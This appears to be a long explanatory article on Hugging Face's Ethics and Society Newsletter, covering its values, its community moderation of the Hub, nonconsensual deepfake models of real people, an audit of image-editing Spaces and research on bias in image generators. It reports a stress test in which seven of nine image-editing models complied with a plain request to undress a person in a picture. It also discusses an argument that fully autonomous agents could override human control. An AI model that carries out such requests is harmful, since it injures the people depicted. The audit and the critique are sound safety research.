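# The Hugging Face Ethics and Society Newsletter

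## What is the newsletter, and who wrote it?

The Hugging Face Ethics and Society Newsletter is a series of seven essays on the ethics of open machine learning, the practice of publishing AI models, data and code for anyone to use and inspect. Staff of Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing AI models, wrote the essays between September 2022 and January 2025. They cover subjects from bias in image generators to American regulation, and the last essay argues against building fully autonomous AI agents.

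Hugging Face's website, the Hub, lets anyone publish and download models, datasets and demos. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, counted more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. The site was already central to the field by 2023, when a researcher at a Berlin internet institute judged the company much more relevant to a machine learning developer's everyday life than OpenAI (HIIG, *Inside Hugging Face*). Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The sale has not closed, and Nvidia is still aiming for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according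 to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

Many of the models on the Hub are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and run the model on their own machine. A closed lab offers its strongest models only through its own service and keeps the parameters private, so it can patch or withdraw a model whenever it likes. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from the computers of people who have already downloaded it, and much of the newsletter discusses what a host can still do about harm. The Hub also hosts Spaces, small applications that let visitors try a model in the browser.

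A model card is a page where a developer states a model's origin, purpose, failures and known biases, and a dataset card does the same for a dataset. Margaret Mitchell, the computer scientist who signed the first newsletter, helped invent the model card while at Google. She told Muller, in *Machine Learning Experts*, that few people there were taking up her work on fairness until she talked to Timnit Gebru, a researcher who wanted datasets to come with datasheets, as hardware does. Mitchell saw that engineers care about launches and would take fairness more seriously if it gave them a standard artifact to produce that counted as a launch.

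### The seven issues

| Issue | Date | Subject | Named authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | 22 September 2022 | The group's values and way of working | Margaret Mitchell |
| #2 | December 2022 | Bias ("Let's talk about bias!") | – |
| #3 | Spring 2023 | Ethical openness | Irene Solaiman, Nima Boscarino, Giada Pistilli, Yacine Jernite, Elizabeth Allendorf |
| #4 | 26 June 2023 | Bias in text-to-image models | Elizabeth Allendorf (according to her profile) |
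| #5 | Second half of 2023 | "Hugging Face Goes to Washington" | – |
| #6 | June 2024 | Data quality | Avijit Ghosh, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee |
| #7 | 13 January 2025 | AI agents | Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Giada Pistilli, Alexandra Sasha Luccioni |

Everything said here about issues #2 and #5 rests on other documents, not on their own text.

Five people signed Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, but its citation lists nine, adding Mitchell, Luccioni, Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis and Nathan Lambert. The citation gives the year but not the month, which has to be inferred from Hugging Face's news list for the group. The list seems to run from newest to oldest. If so, issue #3 came out before issue #4 and after *See how biased AI image models are for yourself* (Heikkilä, 2023), an MIT Technology Review article on the company's bias tools published on 23 March.

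### Issue #1: values without a list

Mitchell wrote Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1* (2022) on behalf of the "Ethics and Society regulars", an open group of staff from across the company who met as equals to discuss machine learning's place in society and Hugging Face's part in it. She began by describing how the company's values had developed as it grew, partly through its users. It started as an open-source business, and she named collaboration, responsibility and transparency as its founding values, because people who code in the open make their choices publicly, under their own names, where others can criticise them. Researchers then began to keep models and data on the Hub, and they brought the expectation of reproducibility, meaning that others can repeat a piece of work and get the same result. As uploads multiplied, staff added documentation requirements and free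 courses, which brought a concern for auditability and for understanding the people and processes behind a system as well as its code.

The regulars thought it "critical that we are not a dedicated team". They reasoned that a company can only make decisions informed by values if everyone involved in its work shares the responsibility for them. Mitchell had previously founded and co-led a dedicated team, Google's Ethical AI team. Presumably they worried that a separate ethics department would let everyone else stop thinking about ethics. Mitchell had described a similar problem to Muller, saying that the people who ought to fill in model cards are often engineers who want to launch and would rather not sit around thinking about ethics.

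The regulars also declined to publish a list of principles for the whole company. "We offer no global list of values or principles here," they wrote, and promised to go on sharing their thinking project by project. They reasoned that putting ethics into practice in AI was still an open research problem, with applied and tested methods only about ten years old, and that a project's foreseeable effects depend on the project. A research group at the company had set a precedent four months earlier with an ethical charter for one project, on models that handle several kinds of data. Hugging Face's *Putting ethical principles at the core of the research lifecycle* (2022) set out that project's principles at the start of the work. Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis had also worked on the ethical and legal grounding of BigScience, an open international collaboration that built the language model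 BLOOM, and described that work in a series for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

The issue announced tools instead of principles. Anyone with a connection to the Hub could now comment directly on models, datasets and Spaces, under a new code of conduct and content guidelines. The company had also added a button that week for flagging a model or Space over an ethical or legal problem. Developers could use a private version of the Hub for secure work, a library for evaluating models, code for finding skews in data, and software that tracks the carbon emissions of a training run. Staff were also drafting Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which permit reuse of a model but forbid the harmful uses they list.

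### What the choice gains and what it costs

The case for reasoning project by project is good, and later issues give examples. In Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #4* (2023), the regular writers compared two uses of image generators. A graphic designer who gets a stereotyped picture can change the prompt and try again. When a forensic artist uses the same kind of model to sketch a suspect, the stereotype may end up attached to a real person. In Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #6*, Ghosh and Kaffee made a similar point about data. A model that predicts heart disease needs detailed patient histories but usually doesn't need patients' phone numbers. A company-wide principle of "fairness" or "privacy" would have been compatible with all of these cases without settling any of them, since someone would still have to look at the specific use.

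An outsider who thinks Hugging Face has behaved badly can't point to a commitment in issue #1 that the company has broken, because a promise to keep thinking about context is almost impossible to break. The regulars evidently saw some use in general rules, since the code of conduct and the content guidelines set them in advance for people who use the Hub. But they wrote no such rules for the company's own research and releases.

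Nathan Lambert gave an example of this in *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, an Interconnects essay he wrote to accompany issue #5. Lambert had worked at Hugging Face on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. To reproduce OpenAI's and Anthropic's work, his team needed to buy such judgements from outside vendors, without fully knowing how those vendors paid and treated their workers. He wrote that the workers' treatment "did not lead the conversation" because the need for an open counterpart to ChatGPT seemed so pressing. As damage control, the team asked for labellers only in the United States, at a higher price. The vendors' contracts also delayed or blocked the release of data the team had meant to share.

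The releases themselves troubled Lambert more. His team put out test models with a warning in the interface that they could produce harmful text, and he asked at what point the right decision would have been not to release them. He had no answer, and admitted that "we still prioritize capabilities over safety". This is one person's account of one team, but it is first-hand and comes from someone sympathetic to the regulars. His question about when not to release a model is one that a written standard is meant to settle in advance.

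Lambert's explanation raises another problem for issue #1. He thought the priorities probably reflected those of the open-source developers Hugging Face serves, and that in the race to reproduce ChatGPT this community cared less about preventing harm than corporate developers did. The regulars had called community discussion the key to finding out which values are at stake. If Lambert is right, such discussion will tend to reflect the values of the people who take part, and people who build models take part more than the people affected by them.

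A project charter can recover some of what is lost if something enforces it. *Stronger Together*, a 2023 paper in Hugging Face's catalogue of its research on AI and society, discusses this using the example of BigScience, where the charter states the values, a licence turns them into terms that bind users, and technical documentation lets others check. This gives outsiders something to check the project against, but it covers only one project at a time. It does not cover the company as a whole, and the sale to Nvidia gives that gap some practical importance. Huang has made commitments that anyone can test, including that developers will not need Nvidia's chips to build on the Hub. The regulars' founding text contains no comparable commitment about what Hugging Face will or will not build, so a new owner would have no such commitment there to keep or openly abandon.

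### The promised rhythm and the seventh issue

The regulars said the newsletter would come out every season, at the equinox and the solstice. They kept to this for the first year, publishing four issues between September 2022 and June 2023. The eighth issue was due in June 2024, but they published the sixth that month. One contributor was still editing the draft on 23 June, a few days after the solstice (frimelle, 2024, *Add subheadings*). By January 2025 they had published seven of the ten issues due.

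*AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025) is the seventh newsletter. It has neither the series name nor a number in its title, but it calls itself a newsletter in the text, its web address numbers it as the seventh, and Mitchell announced it on Hugging Face as the "seasonal newsletter". It is about AI agents, systems that take a goal, split it into steps and carry out the steps without a person directing each one. Mitchell, Ghosh, Pistilli and Luccioni sort them into five levels by how much control the developer gives up. At the lowest level, a program prints what a language model produces. At the second, the model picks between paths that the developer wrote. At the third, it chooses which tool to run and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it determines whether to go on to another step. At the highest level, it writes new code and executes it.

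The authors go through sixteen values that research papers and product marketing attach to agents, and for most of them they list possible benefits and risks. An agent with access to a bank account, for instance, can do its user's shopping but could also empty the account. The authors knew of no benefits for trust or truthfulness. They conclude that the risk to people grows as users cede more control, that semi-autonomous agents may still be worth having, and that nobody should develop fully autonomous ones. The same four repeated the argument a month later in an academic paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025).

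The first of these conclusions does not establish the third. Many of the benefits also grow with autonomy, so rising risk alone is a reason for caution but not for a ban. The case for a ban also depends on the claim that an agent able to write and run its own code, beyond options its developer constrains, could "override all human control". That seems too strong. A developer who runs such an agent on an isolated computer, with no network or accounts, no longer controls what the code does but still controls what it can access and when it stops. The argument is much more convincing for agents that have access to a person's files, passwords and money.

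The recommendation is the kind of rule that issue #1 had avoided. It applies to every project, and an outsider can compare it with what the company does. That comparison is relevant because, in the same essay, Hugging Face reported that it had begun to offer people ways to build agents. Issue #4 had taken a smaller step in this direction in June 2023, when it described consent as one of the company's core values. The regulars never published a full list of these values, but by the end they were more willing to state a general position.

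### Where the work went

No numbered issue from after January 2025 has turned up. The writing continued under other names, much of it from the Machine Learning and Society team, a dedicated group that studies the social and legal context of machine learning and takes part in public policy. In Hugging Face's *Machine Learning and Society @ 🤗*, the team says it also contributes to the wider ethics discussions across the company, so it works alongside the regulars rather than replacing them. Hugging Face's policy page still names the regulars among the people whose expertise informs its submissions to governments. The company once thought it critical not to have a dedicated team, but it now has one, at least for research.

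Hugging Face's catalogue of the team's output has more than fifty entries from the ten months after the seventh issue: papers, datasets, demos, policy responses and many blog posts under individual names. Luccioni wrote about the energy use of AI, Pistilli about consent and companionship, and Jernite about what European law requires of open-source developers. So the newsletter did not stop because the team had run out of things to say. The catalogue lists the seventh newsletter as an ordinary blog post and omits the previous six. A specialist with a finding about data centres has little reason to wait for the next issue, and a post under the specialist's own name shows who is responsible for the argument. But readers can't tell as easily whether anyone else at the company agrees, whereas a newsletter signed on behalf of the regulars at least suggested that others did.

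In late 2025 Pistilli published a retrospective, "3+ Years of ML & Society at Hugging Face". Her Hugging Face profile listed her as Principal Ethicist at the time, and Mitchell's still listed the company among her organisations in May 2026. Lambert had left the company by the time he wrote his essay for issue #5, which he subtitled "Some reflections from my time at HuggingFace".

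## How did the newsletter propose to keep an open platform safe, and did it work?

In issue #3, Hugging Face set out "ethical openness", its name for sharing AI openly while limiting harm through documentation, technical limits on access and community moderation. The scheme relies on users to notice harmful uploads and on uploaders to cooperate once someone complains. This suits disputes between people willing to argue in public, but journalists and researchers found in 2025 and 2026 that it worked badly against people who upload tools for making sexual images of others without their consent.

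### GPT-4chan and the missing rules

In the summer of 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher and YouTuber, trained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for far-right hate. He called the model GPT-4chan, let it post over 30,000 messages on the same board, and put it on the Hub, where anyone could download it or try it in the browser.

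*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reconstructs what happened next. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiments "pretty bad and inappropriate", but said the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser demo. Staff later blocked all access to the model. One user objected that "a model is a tool".

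That objection explains much of why models are hard to moderate. A moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it, but a model produces nothing until someone runs it, and a model that writes hate speech could also help researchers detect it. Gorwa and Veale distinguish three things a host might judge: what the developer intended, what people have done with the model, and what they could do with it. Intentions are the easiest to assess, since the title and model card often reveal them. Detecting actual misuse and anticipating possible misuse both require staff.

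Hugging Face had few written rules at this point. Its first terms of service, from May 2021, did little more than prohibit misleading or unlawful content and allow the company to remove content at its discretion. In August 2022, two months after GPT-4chan, the company published a content policy with guidelines for comments and discussions, but for models and datasets it only invited public feedback.

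### Between open and closed

Solaiman and her colleagues conceded in issue #3 that openness "faces the tension of less risk control". They rejected an "all-or-nothing" view of release, in which a developer either publishes a model for everyone or withholds it, because a model's effects depend so much on context. They argued that more ways to control how people share and reuse a model would allow more openness at less risk.

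The Hugging Face Ethics and Society Newsletter proposed looking at an artifact's origin, how its developers handle it, and how people have used it. GPT-4chan would have done badly on all three. It was trained on posts from a board full of hate speech, its developer released it on forum users who hadn't agreed to take part, and it had already posted thousands of messages. A capable general-purpose model with no record of abuse is much harder to judge this way. The newsletter did promise research into which models had the highest potential for misuse, so the stated plan was not purely reactive.

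Part of the plan was encouragement. After studying Spaces that users had contributed, the group drew up six categories of ethical work to use as tags:

- *Rigorous* projects examine their own failures, protect privacy and tell users about their limits.
- *Consentful* projects support the self-determination of people who use a technology or feel its effects.
- *Socially conscious* projects support social, environmental or scientific efforts.
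- *Sustainable* projects look for ways to make machine learning ecologically sustainable.
- *Inclusive* projects widen the range of people who build machine learning and benefit from it.
- *Inquisitive* projects examine inequality and power.

These tags help people find good examples, but they ask nothing of a developer who ignores them.

The other measures limit access or use. The "Not For All Audiences" tag puts a warning in front of a page with violent or sexual content. Any user can propose the tag, but the page's owner has to accept it. Visitors can click through the warning or turn such warnings off in their settings. The tag spares people an unwelcome surprise but does nothing for a person whose likeness a model reproduces.

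Gating requires users to request access or accept conditions before they download something. Gorwa and Veale give the example of StarCoder, a code-writing model whose users had to agree to its licence and share their contact details with its owners. Under OpenRAIL, a version of the RAIL licences that Hugging Face promoted, users lose their rights to a model if they use it for purposes such as predicting criminality or making realistic depictions of people without declaring them synthetic. Gating strengthens such a licence because courts generally take terms more seriously if users clicked "agree" than if they could have overlooked them. But somebody still has to discover the breach, and the licensor gets no sign that a person is making fake nudes at home with a downloaded model.

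### What happens to a flagged model

Suppose someone uploads an image model that produces realistic pictures of a particular actress, with suggestive examples on its page. Another logged-in user can report the model from the page's menu and explain the problem. The report opens a public discussion in the model's community tab. Hugging Face asks the owner to make a reasonable effort to respond, which might mean showing that the actress agreed, rewriting the model card or taking down the examples. Moderators can close the discussion if it becomes abusive.

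If the community flags the model as high risk, staff consider what to do with it. Training photographs taken without the actress's agreement would count against its origin, an owner who ignores the complaint would count against its handling, and pornographic pictures already in circulation would count against its use. Hugging Face listed four possible responses:

1. Staff can lower the model's visibility, so that it sinks in the trending tab and in users' feeds. The page itself stays up.
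2. They can ask the owner to turn on gating, which puts off casual downloaders and lets the owner control access.
3. They can ask the owner to make the model private, which hides it from the public.
4. They can disable access to it.

The newsletter describes gating a model and making it private as requests, so in this case both depend on the owner. A researcher who has published something careless will probably agree, but an owner who made the model to produce pornography has little reason to, and staff can then really only choose between giving the model less publicity and removing it. The public report is also awkward for the actress, who may not want to start a discussion that tells more people what the model does.

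### The content policy, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, Hugging Face rewrote its content policy and made consent a core value, covering both what users see and how content represents people's identities (*Announcing our new Community Policy*, 2023). The company still preferred users and owners to settle conflicts between themselves, with staff "intervening only when necessary".

According to Gorwa and Veale, the new policy dropped the old distinction between comments and technical material and adopted issue #3's considerations of origin, handling and use. It also listed restricted content, including sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people represented, all sexual content involving minors and, more broadly, any content published without the consent of the people it represents.

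The 2026 version is firmer in some respects. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page in a third-party archive of company terms, restricted content is now "subject to immediate action". The bans on sexual content without consent and on sexual content involving minors remain, and the company still invokes consent when judging material the list does not cover. According to ConductAtlas' summary, uploaders must also now take steps, before they publish anything, to reduce the risk that others will use it to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and users can complain about its decisions.

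### Re-uploaded models of real people

In July 2025 a reporter for 404 Media found more than 5,000 image models on the Hub that reproduced the likenesses of real people, mostly famous women. *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced them to Civitai, a rival site for image models. Civitai had banned models of real people that May under pressure from payment processors, and some of its users organised to copy the deleted models to Hugging Face. They gave the copies generic names such as "Test model" and kept an index on a separate website, so someone browsing the Hub would have had no idea what the models were for and no reason to flag them.

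The reporter identified them with a list of deleted Civitai models that Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich had compiled. The list included each file's hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that is the same for every exact copy. Hugging Face could presumably have used such a list to catch exact copies as they were uploaded. Uploaders could have evaded the check by altering the files slightly, but that takes more effort than typing a false name.

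Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions, but it had an arguable defence under its own rules. The reporter found nothing in the content policy that explicitly banned models of real people, and such a model makes sexual images only when someone asks it to. Two of the models depicted Vladimir Putin, and people might well have wanted those for satire. The reporter's finding is hard to reconcile with the 2023 list, which let Hugging Face restrict anything published without the consent of the people represented. Either the company had dropped that clause by 2025 or the reporter did not read it as covering models.

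GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, leaves less room for this argument. Its *Synthetic media and AI tools* policy bans projects that are designed for, or encourage, using AI tools to make sexually explicit media of people without their consent. Moderators examine how a project is configured and marketed, so they do not need to wait for an image to appear.

About a week after 404 Media's story, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* identified dozens of models on the Hub with explicit file names, clearly made to generate pornographic images of female celebrities. One was meant to generate sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress and had been up for almost five months. Transformer criticized the company by quoting the founding values in issue #1.

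Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, replied that its team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines", and asked people to report such content on the site or by email. Transformer then sent the company the addresses of all the models it had reviewed. By 24 July Hugging Face had removed only some of them, and it had not banned the accounts responsible for most of the uploads.

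The company almost certainly knew about the general problem. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), published two months earlier, analyzed thousands of downloadable model variants on Hugging Face and Civitai to explore how accessible deepfake models had become.

### What people asked of the image editors

The 2025 stories concerned models that people download. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, examined Spaces, which are easier to use and hosted by Hugging Face itself. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reported the results on 28 July 2026. The investigation had three parts, which support rather different conclusions.

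To audit safeguards, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories of generative task and had a language model read the source code of the nearly 500 that output images or video. Only 3% showed any check on their output, and none checked the prompts or images users put in. Some Spaces might send requests to an outside service with its own filter, which wouldn't appear in the Space's code, and the language model may have misread some of the code. These errors would have to be very common to change the results much.

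The researchers then took nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces and asked each, in one plain sentence, to undress a person in a picture. They used an AI-generated picture to avoid harming anyone. Seven of the nine complied. A Space's author can add a filter to block such requests even when the model would comply, but the code audit suggests that few do.

The figure that attracted most attention came from a live experiment in which the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces and recorded what people submitted over a week. The Spaces generated no images and showed every user an error message. The researchers collected 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages, classified them with an AI model and checked a subset by hand. Of the submissions, 73% were sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and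 95% of those people were women. Minors were the target of 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 50 in one week.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual, but this is doubtful. To protect privacy, they recorded nothing that could identify a user, so they can't tell how many people made the requests. Someone who wants a background removed may give up after one error, while someone set on a nude picture may reword the request ten times and count as ten submissions. They also couldn't tell how many of the people in the pictures were real. The 73% therefore applies only to requests that reached a few broken image editors, not to the Hub or to image-editing Spaces generally. The absolute numbers are still bad, since these tools were unadvertised and didn't work.

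### Weak enforcement or a weak design?

Hugging Face told WIRED that there was a "gap" in the safeguards some developers of image-editing tools had adopted, and that the company was working on the problem. It also said that it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Senator Margaret Hassan cited both replies in a letter to Delangue from the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress. She asked which limitations had prevented such filtering or scanning and whether the company had tried it, and requested answers by 20 August.

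A week after publishing the report, the researchers updated the project's web page, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), to describe a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce non-consensual intimate images. They had run it on Spaces and found some that could. Hugging Face's claim was about monitoring every prompt and output, so this doesn't refute it. But it does show that the company has the less demanding option of testing popular Spaces from time to time and requiring a filter on those that fail.

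One explanation for the record since 2023 is that Hugging Face had adequate rules but did not enforce them. Transformer's story is the best evidence. The company had a list of addresses and a policy that plainly covered the material, yet it left some of the models up. Enforcement had looked uneven before. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company had taken down models that made the Chinese president sing but left up equivalent models of Joe Biden. A Hugging Face co-founder had justified one removal partly by a ban on impersonation without consent, so the company was willing to apply a consent rule to models in 2023, at least for Xi. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that many models with their safeguards removed were still on the Hub that November.

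The other explanation is that the design itself is at fault, because it relies mostly on people reporting uploads. If Hugging Face had dealt with every report within an hour, it would have removed the models that Transformer listed, but probably not most of the 5,000 disguised ones, because the people who knew what they were had no wish to report them. Reports would not have helped much with the Spaces either, because a user submits a photograph in private and the woman in it may never find out, while the image editor may look ordinary to everyone else.

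Both explanations are true, but the design seems to account for more of the harm. Community moderation works only if the community can see the problem and objects to it. Issue #3's process also depends on an owner who can be persuaded, and the people copying Civitai's deleted models had organised specifically to keep them available.

The usual defence of an open platform is also weaker for Spaces, because Hugging Face can switch off a Space running on the Hub, whereas it cannot recall a downloaded model. The company already accepts automatic checks for malicious code. It works with a security firm, Protect AI, to scan models and shows users the results before they download, according to the *Hugging Face* guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. A test for what an image editor will produce is harder to build than a virus scan, and it would flag many general-purpose tools with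 legitimate uses. Gating those tools or requiring a filter on them would be reasonable, and is the sort of middle course that issue #3 recommended.

The supply of this material looks fairly concentrated. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of how AI companies' choices affect misuse, found that a small number of models accounted for a disproportionate share of sexual AI video online, and that a few platforms distributed most of their variants. If that is right, stricter checks at a few large hosts could reduce the supply considerably. The material might still move elsewhere, as it did when Civitai banned it, but each move takes effort.

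### What regulators have done

Australia has obtained the clearest change. eSafety (2025) warned Hugging Face that Australians were downloading models from sites like the Hub and using them to make child sexual exploitation material, including depictions of real children. The company then changed its terms to require uploaders to reduce risk. It must now enforce those terms whenever it learns of a breach, and eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if an online company breaks the country's industry codes and standards. The new terms improve on flagging because uploaders must act before publication. But Hugging Face itself still only has to act once it learns of a breach, and the change does not cover sexual images of adults.

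Transformer reported in July 2025 that sharing non-consensual sexual images was already illegal in Britain and creating them soon would be, but that no law explicitly banned distributing the tools used to make them.

European authorities responded within days of the AI Forensics report. France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and the French police's reporting service for illegal online content, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026). The Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026).

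The European Parliament had already approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make intimate images without consent or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The ban was due to take effect on 2 December 2026, once the member states' governments had adopted it in the Council. It applies to the companies that develop such systems and the people who use them, and a host like Hugging Face does not clearly belong to either group. Gorwa and Veale had pointed out the same gap in the draft AI Act in 2023. They also thought the site was probably too small for the strictest duties under the Digital Services Act, which begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Smaller platforms must still enforce their own terms proportionately, so enforcing Hugging Face's ban on sexual content without consent is not purely voluntary in Europe.

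## What did the newsletter say about bias, data and documentation, and how has it held up?

The people who copied deepfake models to the Hub knew what they were doing, but bias can arise without bad intentions. A developer can collect pictures from the web, train a model in good faith and end up with one that draws a man whenever somebody asks for a chief executive.

Hugging Face devoted issue #2, published in December 2022, to this subject. In issue #4, the regulars cited an earlier newsletter, almost certainly that one, for the view that every step of development offers a chance to tackle bias, from choosing who takes part and defining the task to curating the data and training the model. This view fits issue #1, in which they wanted everyone involved in a project to share responsibility for its values.

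### Where bias enters an image generator

Issue #4 applied the idea to text-to-image models, which produce pictures from a written description. Hugging Face listed five places where bias can get in:

- *Training data.* Pictures and captions from the web carry stereotypes with them. If the captions are mostly English, the model tends to reflect Western ideas of other places. The regulars illustrated this by asking Stable Diffusion and ERNIE-ViLG, a Chinese model, for "a house in Beijing" and comparing the results.
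- *Data filtering.* OpenAI found that filtering the training data for its DALL-E 2 model could amplify bias. It suspected that the data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, or that the filters were themselves biased.
- *Inference*, the stage at which a trained model responds to a prompt. Many generators rely on CLIP, a model that matches text with images and tends to treat white, middle-aged and male as the default. A prompt that leaves gender open may therefore produce a man.
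- *Internal representation.* A model encodes what it has learned as positions in an abstract space, and researchers can push its pictures along a direction such as gender. A project called Fair Diffusion used this to draw a more varied set of firefighters.
- *Output filtering.* Stable Diffusion's safety filter mostly caught sexual images and missed violent or gory ones.

The output-filtering example shows an incomplete filter more than a biased one. The point about inference has the best support from later research. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared neutral, feminine and masculine versions of the same prompts and traced gender bias to the text embedding, the numbers the system converts a prompt into before generating an image. The pattern held across three versions of Stable Diffusion, which used two different text encoders between them. An image generator trained on carefully balanced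 pictures could still inherit bias from its text encoder.

The regulars thought the harm from bias depends on the use, so they contrasted a designer's tool with one for police sketches of suspects. The police example is more worrying in light of a study reviewed in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024). In that study, Stable Diffusion gave dark skin to more than 80% of the people it drew as "inmates", although people of colour make up less than half of the US prison population.

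### The Stable Bias study

Issue #4 drew on the company's research. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2. Three of its four authors worked at Hugging Face.

The researchers objected to the obvious way of measuring bias, which is to generate many images of doctors and count the women. They argued that an invented person has no gender or ethnicity to count, and that nobody can reliably tell a real person's identity from their appearance either. Fixed labels would have built the researchers' own assumptions into the result.

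The researchers instead compared the systems' pictures with one another. First they requested portraits of people at work, varying the words for gender (man, woman, non-binary person or simply person) and for ethnicity. The 68 combinations gave 2,040 pictures. An image-analysis model converted each picture into a list of numbers, and an algorithm sorted the pictures into 24 clusters by similarity. The researchers then requested portraits of people in 146 professions, without mentioning gender or ethnicity, and checked which cluster each portrait resembled. They could then say that a portrait of a laboratory technician resembled pictures from "woman" prompts without having to declare that it showed a woman.

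A single cluster, dominated by pictures from prompts for white men or for people of no stated gender, took in 40.1% of the profession portraits. The four clusters in which the word "woman" was most prominent took in 25.5% between them. The researchers also ranked the professions by the share of women in the US workforce, divided them into five groups and compared the systems with the official figures:

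| Professions, by share of women | Women in the US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

The columns for the three systems give the share of portraits that fell into "woman" clusters. Stable Diffusion 1.4's share was close to the share of women in the real workforce at both ends of the range and well below it in between, while DALL-E 2's was below it throughout. The results for ethnicity were similar. In the professions with the highest share of Black workers, 22.1% of the workforce is Black, but only 16.8% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's portraits and 4.5% of DALL-E 2's fell into clusters associated with "Black".

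A portrait that most people would take for a woman can fall into some other cluster, so the gaps between the systems and the workforce are approximate. The ranking of the systems is more secure, because the researchers got the same order with a different method. They had a captioning model describe the portraits and looked at the captions that mentioned gender. Those captions referred to women 38% of the time for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2, while women hold 47% of the jobs. DALL-E 2, the closed system, did worst and was also the hardest to study. OpenAI had announced a technique for making its pictures more diverse, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it was altering their prompts.

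They ran the same test on 11 of the Hub's most downloaded text-to-image models. All were based on Stable Diffusion, but the diversity of their output varied with how developers had adapted them. A good result for a base model is therefore weak evidence about the variants people build on it.

### Has bias fallen since?

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. They concluded that general-purpose models had become less biased over time, while models for art and anime had become more biased.

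This is less relevant to issue #4 than it sounds, because the researchers did not measure gender or ethnic bias. They asked each model for pictures of 100 random objects and measured how evenly unrequested objects turned up, how far the objects in a picture differed from those in the prompt, and how often a classifier failed to recognise the requested object. By these measures, an anime model that draws an anime character whatever the prompt is heavily biased, even though its users presumably wanted anime. The progress was also uneven. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored better than version 1.4, but the popular XL version, released between them, scored worse than either.

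*BiasIG* (2026) is closer to the regulars' concern. It tested eight image generators for social bias and found that all but the oldest were fairly balanced by sex but did much worse on racial diversity. The models also produced stereotyped images when prompted to show several people together. The balance by sex suggests some improvement on gender since *Stable Bias*, but the methods differ too much to measure it. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the newest generators may behave differently.

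In 2023 the regulars complained that there was no standard benchmark for bias in image generators. Researchers have since produced many benchmarks, but none has become the standard. Wan and colleagues reviewed 36 papers and found that most used their own lists of prompts and that scoring methods varied. Of these papers, 32 covered gender, most of them in relation to occupation, but only six covered cultural bias and only six included genders other than men and women. BiasIG added another benchmark two years later. Without a standard, a developer can still choose a test on which its model shows little bias.

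### Whose society should a model show?

A developer who could set these proportions at will would have to decide what they should be. The regulars considered models that "represent society as we wish it to be", asked whose wishes those would be, and left the question open.

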